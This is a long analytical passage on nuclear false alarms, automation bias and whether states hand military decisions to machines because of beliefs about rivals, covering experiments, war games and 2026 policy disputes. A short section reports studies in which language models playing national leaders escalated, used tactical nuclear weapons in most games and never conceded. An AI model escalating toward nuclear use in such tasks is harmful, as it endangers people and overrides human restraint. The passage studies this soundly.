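Officers therefore considered a possible attack on North America about once every four days. They went on to a threat assessment four times. The training scenario and the faulty chip accounted for two of these. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, and one had a possible path that reached North America. In October 1979 part of an old rocket falling out of orbit showed up on radar as a submarine missile off Oregon. Odom took the call at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski in a note, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), that he found it "chilling" and wondered how to use his last four or five minutes.

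The official figures don't quite agree. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment on 6 June 1980, apparently in error. The figures also leave out false data produced inside the computers. NORAD guessed that this happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record before June 1980.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over a million ordinary days, there would be roughly one attack, which the system would almost certainly catch, and roughly 1,000 false alarms. So about one in 1,000 alarms on ordinary days would be real.

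Now suppose there is a crisis, and a leader puts the chance of an attack that day at one in 100. By Bayes's rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.0099 / 0.01089 ≈ 0.91.

An alarm from this system multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, whatever they were before. If the leader thought before the alarm that the chance of an attack that day was above about one in 1,000, the alarm is more likely to be real than false.

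But the one in 100 is only the leader's belief. If the rival has no intention of attacking, every alarm is false, but the leader will still be 91% sure that this one is real. Scott Sagan makes a similar point about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. He argues that American officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers if the alarms had come during a serious political crisis.

Beliefs about a rival's automation can therefore also do harm when a state automates nothing in response. A leader who thinks the rival's software could start a war by mistake may raise the estimated chance of an attack from one in a million to one in 1,000, even in quiet times. A false alarm would then seem about as likely to be real as not.

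The arithmetic also shows why the second set of sensors mattered so much. Assuming the radars have the same error rates as the satellites and the two err independently, the probability of an attack in the crisis falls from 91% after a satellite alarm to 9% if the radars show nothing when they should be detecting missiles. On an ordinary day, even if both raised an alarm, the probability of an attack would be only about 50%.

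Petrov's argument about five missiles can also lower the crisis figure to 9%. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually look like that, his alarm multiplied the odds of a real attack by about ten instead of 990. A person can therefore add a lot by knowing what an attack should look like, if that knowledge is correct.

### Does a person save the day?

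The record of these alarms is biased toward safe endings, because an alarm that started a nuclear war might have left no archive to study. The sample is also small. The five best-known alarms (November 1979, two in June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995) all ended safely, but if people failed in 45% of such cases, they would still get through five in a row about 5% of the time. The 147 possible threats in the American counts are better evidence of competence, though most were probably easy to dismiss.

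People also make mistakes when no computer has misled them. A few weeks before Petrov's shift, Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the most direct counterexample. Those crews had more power than Petrov because they could prevent the shot, but they still deferred to the machine. An air-defence crew has much less time than a warning officer to look for a second source, and Petrov had the unusual advantage of having worked on the software he doubted. Human approval can mean very different things in the two settings.

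Horowitz fears that automation bias could lead "a future Petrov" to leave the judgment to the machine. The experiments he cites, which date from 1998 to 2018, mostly studied other kinds of work, including work in aircraft cockpits and electronic prescribing. There is little direct evidence about missile-warning officers or officers using current AI. Armed forces could reduce the bias by letting trainees experience the machine's failures, and some of the research he cites examines such training. Horowitz also describes the opposite error, a "trust gap", in which people underrate a machine that has improved. Petrov's distrust of the satellites would have been a terrible mistake if the missiles had been real.

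A more recent case comes from a conventional war, the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the targeting process. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents this as a danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. We can't tell from one strike how much the software contributed, but a person's approval of a target doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the intelligence behind it.

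In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI to understand events or have to use it to keep up. Sensor fusion would make this worse if it hid the kind of separate readings that officers compared in 1980.

### Could AI cut the false alarms?

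Agahi also describes the case for AI in early warning. Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force is meant to reduce false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles, or flag sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. American satellite data was already compared this way with earlier signatures in 1980, but modern software could use far more data and compare it in more detail.

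It helps to ask what such software would have done about the four famous failures:

- In 1983 it might well have helped. Sunlight on clouds is a natural event with a predictable geometry, and the Russians later adjusted their own software to filter it out.
- In 1980 a better missile detector would have made no difference, because the chip corrupted the message after the computers had analysed the data. A program that compared outgoing messages with the data behind them would have caught the fault. NORAD added one soon afterwards, without any AI.
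- In 1979 software that judged the display alone would probably have reported a massive attack, since that is what the scenario simulated. It would have needed the separate sensor feeds, as the officers did.
- In 1995 there was a real rocket, and the missing fact was a message from Norway.

AI therefore has most to offer where the trouble lies in the sensors, and less where it lies in procedures or communications.

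In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues objected that machine learning was too easy to fool to work without human control in nuclear operations, but models have changed so much since then that this is weak evidence about current software. Klare's objection about the lack of data from real attacks has held up better. Software can learn from test launches to recognise a launch, but not to judge what it means, which, as Agahi notes, depends on the political and military situation.

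Suppose AI cut false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000 without missing more attacks. The chance of a false alarm during a ten-day crisis would drop from 1% to 0.1%. But if an alarm did sound during the crisis, the leader would be 99% sure it was real, up from 91%. An officer would see a false alarm once in 27 years on average, and might serve a whole career without learning what one looks like.

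Whether this is safer overall depends on how often people would believe a false alarm today. If they would believe one in ten, even complete deference to the better system would leave the chance of a mistaken response unchanged. If they would believe one in 100, complete deference would make a mistaken response ten times as likely. No one can tell from five famous alarms that ended well which figure is closer to the truth.

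## How do people in experiments and war games respond to a rival's automation?

Historical records seldom show which fear led a government to act as it did. An experimenter can tell some people that a rival has automated its decisions, tell others that it hasn't, and compare what they choose. Several of the studies below come close to this, but none changed only that belief and then counted how many people delegated their own decisions to a machine.

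### When other countries are building the weapons

A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz tested whether context changes that view. He asked some respondents the question without context and gave others a reason to favour the weapons, for example that they would protect American troops. Without context, 48% were opposed and 38% in favour. Support was higher among those given a reason.

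In a later lecture, covered in the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people were also more likely to support autonomous weapons if they heard that other nations were developing them. When those nations were adversaries, he said, the moral "qualms go away".

This is the most direct evidence that believing a rival has autonomy makes people want it for their own side. It connects the first link of the chain to something like the third, at least for public opinion.

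In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected to the experiment because all of Horowitz's framings favoured the weapons and none mentioned robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. Horowitz replied that her survey had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so he wanted to test whether anything could change their minds. Her objection is a good one if the aim is to learn what Americans really think, but it matters less here because the argument requires only that news about a rival shifts opinion.

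A more serious problem, which Horowitz raises himself, is that a question about autonomous weapons measures attitudes to autonomy and attitudes to weapons together. People who hear that an adversary is building a weapon may want it too, whether or not it is autonomous. To separate the two attitudes, some respondents would have to hear that the adversary was building an equally powerful weapon under human control. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, and supporting a weapon's development is very different from letting it fire.

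There seems to be no proper replication. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a related experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, but not whether the enemy had automated anything. The type of enemy had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons.

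### A Russian threat run by a computer

The best experiments on nuclear automation test whether people give way to it, rather than whether they automate in response. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British citizens and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Putin keeps control of the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects the NATO attack. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, so respondents didn't have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing about the AI system.

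The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the two public surveys, each person read one version. There were too few members of Parliament to divide into groups, so each of them read both versions in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| **Did automation make a launch seem likelier?** | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes, by over 13 points | No, about 39% either way |
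| **Did it make people readier to back down?** | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier?** | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

In the first survey, 10.9% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line under the human-controlled threat, compared with 20% under the automated one. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it.

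The politicians were more willing to give way to the automated threat, even though they didn't think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer as they would with Putin. In the earlier paper, they also suggest that politicians may find it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they can point to something unprecedented.

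The first explanation works only if the politicians dislike uncertainty itself, as many people do. Someone who simply multiplies the harm of a nuclear strike by its probability has no reason to treat a shaky 39% differently from a firm 39%. The voter explanation doesn't require this dislike, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The result may also be partly luck, since nine points among 117 politicians is about ten people. Each politician had read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this seldom distorts such experiments.

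Participants in the experiment were told it was confirmed that Russia had delegated its launch decision, then asked whether Britain should fight. They weren't asked whether Britain should delegate its own decision, so the experiment doesn't test whether believing a rival has automated leads a state to do the same. They could choose to back down, which isn't an option in the payoff example, where a state either automates or keeps human control.

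The first survey included one question about preparing for the future, on support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to increase that support, but it didn't. Nor did it make people see Russia as more threatening or more strongly support keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. The researchers think this is partly because any nuclear threat from Moscow already alarmed people about as much as the questions could measure. The result is still mild evidence against the chain, because people didn't want to arm more in response to an automated threat than to an equally explicit human-controlled one. The researchers didn't ask the politicians any of these questions.

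The study is more informative about another reason to automate, which is to gain leverage. If a machine-run threat makes opponents give way, an aggressive state might build one whatever its rival has done. Other states might then copy it because it worked rather than because it frightened them. From the outside, this would look just like automation driven by fear of a rival. Schwartz and Horowitz think the incentive is limited because the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable.

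### Teams that might lose control of their missiles

Players did delegate in one large war game. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer recruited 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), who formed 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour was seizing a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

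The researchers varied whether teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether they learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some teams learned only one of these things, some learned both, and some learned neither.

None of the teams that knew their own command system was vulnerable but had no cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, even in the second scenario, while 21% of teams that had only the cyber weapon did. In the first scenario, about 60% of players whose teams had only the vulnerability said it had made them more restrained.

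But the researchers report that many vulnerable teams also looked for ways to make sure they could retaliate. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would have disconnected its command system and brought it "to an autonomous level". A third authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate if the neighbour attacked with nuclear weapons or disabled the command system, and told the neighbour so. Some of these teams hoped to deter the cyberattack by making it pointless.

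This supports the step from the second link to the third. People who fear they won't be able to respond sometimes delegate the response to other people or to machines. This fits the Soviet Union's reasons for building Perimeter. As in the Cold War, some players turned to human commanders rather than machines. But the evidence is mainly quoted plans, not a measured difference between the groups, so it doesn't show how strongly the vulnerability pushed teams towards automation.

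The game did not test the first link, because the threat came from the neighbour having found a way to break into the command system. The neighbour would have been just as dangerous if people had made all its decisions. The game did not test the fourth link either, because no opposing team read the plans and responded to them.

### Playing against a rival that delegates

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a smaller game in which a force that relied heavily on machine decisions faced one that mostly didn't. China played against the United States and Japan, and all three had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has retold the game move by move.

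China relied on a central AI system for many battlefield decisions. On the system's instructions, it sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets and declared victory after they withdrew out of range.

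The American and Japanese side could see that its opponent had delegated a great deal to machines, and its own caution lost it the initiative. If seeing a rival automate strongly pushed states to do the same, its players should have begun handing over more decisions at that point. In the Sasakawa account, they mostly kept people in charge to the end, except early on, when they set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands while China only watched.

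RAND found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This is a fourth motive, besides fear, leverage and the practical advantages of machines. It would also lead one side to visibly automate more after the other displayed its own automation.

RAND also concluded that machine speed had led to unintended escalation. The Sasakawa account puts more weight on two other causes. Nobody could tell the intent behind the Chinese system's actions, and the players found it easy to attack machines with no one aboard. This was one game without a comparison group, so different players, or the same ones on another day, might have followed China's example.

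In 2023, for *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS ran 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security through a simulated crisis between two invented nuclear powers. It compared two groups that faced the same military balance, policy goals and moves by the rival. The only difference was that one group knew how far the rival had adopted AI and the other did not. Each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options.

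In the first round, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices. The players without information about the rival's AI talked more about diplomacy because they wanted to find out what it could do. That is a sensible reaction, and it interrupts the process before beliefs about a rival's AI lead a state to automate its own decisions.

The lack of a significant difference proves little, however, because with about 15 players in each group, a test would reliably detect only a very large effect on any single yes-or-no choice, such as 30% of one group picking an option and 80% of the other. CSIS also varied whether players *knew* the rival's level of AI, and nobody compared an automated rival with one run by people.

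Players may also resist delegation because they don't trust the machines. In a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study of AI in nuclear command, participants had more confidence in advice from people than in advice from software. The study also reports that its interviews, panels and exercise confirmed the danger of a "race to the bottom" in adopting AI. Experts' agreement that such a race could happen is useful, but it is weaker evidence than observing one. The participants' distrust of software would tend to slow such a race.

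### A simulated arms race

None of these games ran long enough to show two states reacting to each other for years, but a computer model can simulate such a period. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), from TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the defence ministry among others, simulates 30 years of rivalry between a dominant nation and a rising one. It uses system dynamics, a method that tracks how quantities such as budgets and weapons stocks feed back into one another.

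In the model, each nation estimates how many autonomous systems the other has, and may be wrong by about 25% in either direction. It then aims for a margin of superiority over that estimate and spends accordingly. Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times with different starting conditions. They counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50% in five years.

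About 40% of the runs ended in a race, not the majority reported in the paper's abstract. In about 80% of the races, both nations' spending surged. Races were more likely when the rising nation started far behind and both nations reacted quickly to each other. Races were more intense when the rising nation came close to overtaking the other in the quality of its systems.

A simpler calculation shows why reaction speed matters. Suppose two nations have 100 systems each. Each wants 10% more than the other has but overestimates the other's total by 25%, so each aims for 100 × 1.25 × 1.1, or about 138. If they repeat this every year, each has about 490 after five years, compared with about 138 if they react only once in that time. If they instead underestimate each other by 25%, the target is about 83, so neither builds more.

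Wilmes and van Waas also tested an agreement to cap autonomy at a human in the loop, meaning that a machine acts only after a person approves. The cap reduced the share of runs with a race from 40% to 29%. With quality capped, the nations competed on quantity instead, and the dominant nation won only 12% of the remaining races, down from 26%. In the thesis behind the model, *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023), however, Wilmes wrote that the cap did not reduce racing significantly. Interfering with the rising nation's access to money, scientists and components worked better, reducing races to 10% of runs, but the model did not include the effects on trade or diplomacy.

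The model can't test whether fear of a rival's autonomy drives a state to automate, because its designers wrote that reaction into the equations. It shows what follows if states do react that way. Even then, the states compete in spending and hardware. Wilmes and van Waas assumed that AI would keep improving whether or not the nations were racing, so no government in the model decides to take a person out of the loop because it fears a rival.

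They also represented stricter ethical standards as a need for more operators with longer training. A nation that insists on human control tends to lose in the model, largely because of this assumption. They did not distinguish weapons suited to attack from weapons suited to defence, a difference Jervis thought greatly affected how frightened states become.

### Language models as leaders

Some researchers have let language models play the leaders. Early in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, occasionally to nuclear war. Kenneth Payne's more recent study, described in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, had a similar result, with tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Skyresearch's *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*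 reports that there were only 21 games and that no model ever chose to make a concession. But the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) found that an AI gave more defensive advice than the human team, which threatened force and launched cyberattacks. An article in War on the Rocks reasonably calls for controlled, repeated games to calibrate AI players. These simulations bear on how much a state might lose by delegating, but they can't show whether fear of a rival would make people delegate.

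### An experiment that would test the chain

Most of the people in these studies have never held a command. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally responded to experimental changes much as the public did. But in their own study, politicians and the public disagreed about whether automation made a launch more likely, either deliberately or by accident, which is a reason not to rely on that similarity. Schneider and colleagues' players included many senior professionals, but only 16% of all players called themselves nuclear experts.

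A direct test would recruit officers and officials who work on air defence or nuclear command, and give each of them one of three briefings about the same rival with the same weapons:

- The rival's officers approve every launch, which takes ten minutes.
- The rival's officers approve every launch, but constant drilling has cut this to one minute.
- The rival's software approves launches, which takes one minute.

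After being briefed, participants would write standing orders for their own side. They could change nothing, protect their command posts, give officers authority in advance, let a machine act unless someone stops it, or remove people from the decision altogether. The researchers would count how many chose each option and ask participants how likely they thought a rival attack was, to see whether fear explained the choice. Comparing responses to the first two briefings would show the effect of speed, and comparing responses to the last two would show the effect of autonomy, which no study so far has isolated.

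Half the participants should have missiles that are sure to survive a first strike. If Horowitz is right about second-strike capability, the rival's automation should affect those participants less. The experiment should also have separate air-defence and nuclear versions, because people may be more willing to automate one than the other.

Testing the fourth link would require opposing pairs of players and several rounds. After each round, players would get an imperfect intelligence report on what the other side had delegated. In a control group, the reports would describe a scripted rival that never changed. If delegation rose just as fast in the control group, players would be responding to the crisis rather than to each other.

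If 20% of participants would delegate against the fast human rival and 40% against the automated one, detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 80 participants for each of the three briefings, or 240 in all, before splitting them by the safety of their missiles. If teams of five made the decisions, the experiment would need 1,200 people, about twice as many as Schneider and colleagues gathered over two years. Testing individuals would be easier. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) recruited 107 national security experts for a game about a US–China crisis, so recruiting a few hundred is ambitious but not unrealistic.

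Serving officers might give the answer that official policy expects, and no game can make them afraid of dying. But the comparison between briefings would still be valid if any reluctance to admit to delegating was about equally strong in each group. If officers delegated more against a faster rival but no more against an automated one, a rival's promise to keep people in charge would do little to calm them. If they delegated more against an automated rival that was no faster, knowing whether such a promise was true would be very useful.

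## Are states automating today because of what they believe about rivals?

American officials have talked publicly for more than ten years about rivals that might let machines make military decisions. If fear of a rival's automation drives states to automate, it should appear among the reasons for handing particular decisions to machines, as well as in speeches. In the cases with enough public detail to check, fear of a rival's automation is mostly absent from those reasons.

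### What Robert Work believed

Work explained the belief in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a speech he gave at CNAS in December 2015, three months before he warned of a competitor more willing to delegate to machines. He said American intelligence suggested that adversaries were already considering moving to AI and autonomy. China was investing heavily in robotics, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, had said that a fully robotic unit might soon be able to fight independently.

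Like Horowitz, Work suspected that autocrats prefer machines to people they distrust, and he predicted that they would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His example was a Soviet plan for a fully automated system to find and strike targets. He added at the Washington Post event in March 2016 that such weapons would keep the power to act among a handful of leaders, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*.

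None of this showed that Russia or China had delegated any decisions to machines. A state can invest in AI without delegating decisions to it, Gerasimov was making a forecast, and Work himself called his argument about authoritarian regimes a hypothesis. In the worked example's terms, Work's *p* was high, but he had very little direct evidence for it.

Work didn't conclude that the United States should do the same. He expected people working with machines to beat machines working alone, and mentioned a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers defeated both grandmasters and machines. On this view, a rival that removed its people would weaken itself. He wanted machines to decide only where an attack came too fast for people, as in air defence and cyber defence. He therefore accepted the first link in the chain, that the rival would automate, but not the second, that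 this made human decisions inadequate.

Work's confidence depended on the chess example carrying over to war, and chess programs now play so well that a human partner adds little. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, already doubted Work's optimism in August 2016. *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (Hurst, 2016) reports Kendall's warning that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries let robots fire on their own. Army leaders answered that such robots would shoot civilians.

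Work also had doubts. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes him asking in May 2016 how the United States would respond if competitors went to "Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly. In May 2017 he still gave the same answer about American weapons, telling an audience, "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit" (Breaking Defense, 2017). For about a year and a half, senior officials feared a rival's automation and argued about it without changing their declared policy.

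### A race against unnamed adversaries

By January 2026 the tone in Washington was much more urgent. The Pentagon had begun calling itself the Department of War, and on 9 January its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a new AI strategy that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend.

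By speed, he mostly meant adopting AI quickly. The forces are to receive new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not set by law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is policy rather than law, so on paper the board might be able to waive its requirements too.

Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven priority projects, comes closer to delegation. It is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth did not specify whether an agent could authorise a strike or would only prepare one for an officer to approve.

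The strategy never mentions China or Russia. It refers to "adversaries" and says the United States already leads them in AI. Hegseth could have signed the same memo even if he had been certain that a Chinese officer approved every shot, because the belief it states is about who is ahead, not about how much rivals let AI decide.

The memo may matter more for its effect on other governments' beliefs. A Chinese analyst who reads it learns that Washington wants AI agents in its kill chains and will accept imperfect alignment to get them sooner. That is better evidence of American delegation than Work had of Russian delegation in 2015.

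European officials also talk about how fast rivals are moving. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) carries a Reuters report from the February summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, where Ruben Brekelmans made his remark about a prisoner's dilemma. He meant that governments wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. He said that Russia and China were "moving very fast" and that this made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

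Brekelmans was describing fast progress, not machines that had taken over decisions, and he thought it called for caution as well as haste. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the summit's non-binding declaration that day, and the United States and China did not sign. The low number of signatures doesn't prove the dilemma, because states may have had other reasons to hold back. Several delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. An adviser on the process also thought that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies than those about 60 countries had endorsed at each of the two earlier summits.

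### What Chinese and Russian officers see

There is much less public evidence of what Chinese and Russian officers believe about American autonomy. They have written mostly about the future of war in general. Scharre notes that some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. He cites, among others, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who published an article on AI on the Chinese military's news site in 2016. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

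An officer who accepts this theory expects the United States to automate because he thinks the technology will force everyone to. This belief about the rival's autonomy comes from a theory of war rather than from anything the rival did, so he doesn't need intelligence about American command posts to hold it. American assurances about current procedures would do little to ease his worry, which is about procedures ten years from now. The fear that Saalman reported, of American software finding mobile missile launchers, is about surveillance rather than autonomy.

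Chinese forces also seem to be preparing to fool their rivals' AI. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), they have practised in recent war games how to "break intelligence", in battles where each side uses AI to distort what the other's AI perceives. A military that thinks its opponent depends on software can respond this way without handing over any of its own decisions, though it would need skilful deception and possibly a lot of AI.

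The public record on Russia is mostly Gerasimov's forecast. American officers quoted it in a U.S. military journal from NDU Press (2016) as a sign of what Russia intended. It contains no evidence of what Russia thought the United States had automated.

Work's policy would have made that hard to judge. He planned to reveal some capabilities to deter rivals and conceal others for use in war, and he wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the black curtain". He recalled that after Assault Breaker, an American demonstration of precision weapons in 1977, the Soviet Union held a large exercise based on what it thought had happened. He counted this as a success because it shook Soviet confidence. If the concealed capabilities involve automation, the same policy encourages a rival to assume that the United States has delegated more decisions to machines than it has.

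### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is a promising place to look for evidence that beliefs about a rival's AI autonomy lead a state to automate its own decisions, because Ukrainian intelligence has already publicly described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous.

Jamming, however, is reason enough for Ukraine to automate. In 2015, long before the V2U existed, Work described how Russian forces jammed satellite navigation signals and made Ukrainian drones "drop out of the sky". A small attack drone is most exposed near its target, where it flies low and close to enemy jammers.

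Suppose, with invented numbers, that jamming breaks the link between pilot and drone before impact on 70% of flights, and that the pilot hits the target on all the others. The hit rate is 30%. If software takes over when the link breaks and hits half the time, the rate rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, which more than doubles the hits from the same pilots and number of drones. This gain is the same whether or not Russian drones have pilots.

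The example also shows why a shortage of pilots would push an army the same way. In 2015 Work was already describing plans for one commander to direct a whole swarm, whereas each aircraft had previously needed several operators. Jamming looks like the stronger of the two motives. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. Each of these drones still needs a pilot, who is no faster than before, so the fibre would not help an army whose main fear was slow human decisions.

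The software's task can also be quite narrow. If a pilot picks a target vehicle and the drone flies only the last few hundred metres by itself, it resembles much older weapons. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot firing a missile at what he believes is an enemy radar. The missile later switches on its own seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with nobody supervising.

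Russia's autonomous drones could still lead Ukraine to automate for a different reason. Defenders can't stop a drone by jamming its radio link if it flies without one, so they have to shoot it down. If dozens arrive together, a gun that aims and fires by itself becomes attractive. Ukrainian commanders who bought such guns for this reason would be reacting to a correct belief about Russian autonomy, and Russian commanders facing Ukrainian drones could reason the same way. This is closer to the chain than anything else in the war, but the cause would be the loss of a countermeasure, not a fear that Russian software makes decisions faster than Ukrainian officers. Confirming that this has happened would require finding that reasoning in the orders for the guns.

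### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile-defence system, which would place some American weapons in space. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thinks it needs autonomy. *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek, describes his hypothetical case in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He told Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that it would be impractical to station people in space to see, target and shoot the missile in that time. AI might also have to tell missiles from decoys and choose which weapon to use.

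Decoys may be a bigger problem for a human crew than having only 90 seconds. If 50 missiles each released four decoys, the defence would have to sort 250 objects. A crew that looked at them one at a time would have 0.36 seconds for each. More crews would help, but they would then have to agree on who was shooting at what.

The argument works just as well if a Chinese general personally approves every launch. Israel's Iron Dome is a similar case, though it defends against much cruder missiles. Work explained that its computer predicts where each incoming rocket will land and decides not to fire at those that would fall on empty ground. Israel delegated this decision because the rockets were fast and numerous, even though the groups firing them had not automated their own decisions.

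Michael also defended the delegation as low-risk, since the weapon would be in space and "just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". The US Navy could have defended its automatic guns in much the same way. The argument is good when missiles are already on their way, but weaker for an interceptor that has to strike soon after launch, when the software might mistake a research rocket like the one in 1995 for a missile. China may in any case care less about who fires the interceptors than about whether its own missiles could still get through.

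### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company, has an unusually full public record because it went to court. According to an April 2026 court order published by Reason (2026), the department began using Claude, the company's family of AI models, in military operations in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later appeals court opinion, reports that the company's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy, however, required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. It refused, and on 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk.

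Officials gave several reasons for wanting the restrictions gone.

| Reason | Who gave it | Does it depend on a rival automating? |
|---|---|---|
| The government, not a company, should control military operations | Michael; Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general | No |
| A hypersonic missile may leave only 90 seconds | Michael | No |
| Nobody can foresee 20 years of uses, so exceptions won't work | Michael | No |
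| Rivals like China could also give their drone swarms more autonomy | Michael, as the Associated Press paraphrased him | Yes |

The argument about control appears most often. Michael made it in the negotiations, according to a person who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Blanche repeated it after the April order, writing that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

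Officials therefore gave rivals' conduct as one reason among several, and they described what China could do without claiming that it had done so. Outside the government, a commentary in Small Wars Journal made the argument about China more directly, but it cited Chinese investment rather than any delegation of decisions to AI.

The talks also suggest that China was not the sticking point. Michael said Anthropic offered an exception when he raised the hypersonic missile scenario, and another for drone swarms. He refused to keep negotiating exceptions one by one because he couldn't list every future use in advance. If his main worry had been keeping up with Chinese autonomy in those two situations, the exceptions would have largely addressed it.

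In a public statement, Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but judged that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. It offered to work with the department to improve the systems' reliability. The company disputes parts of Michael's account and says its restrictions didn't affect anything the department was already doing with Claude. So the dispute was over permission to delegate decisions later, and is not itself a case of a state handing one over.

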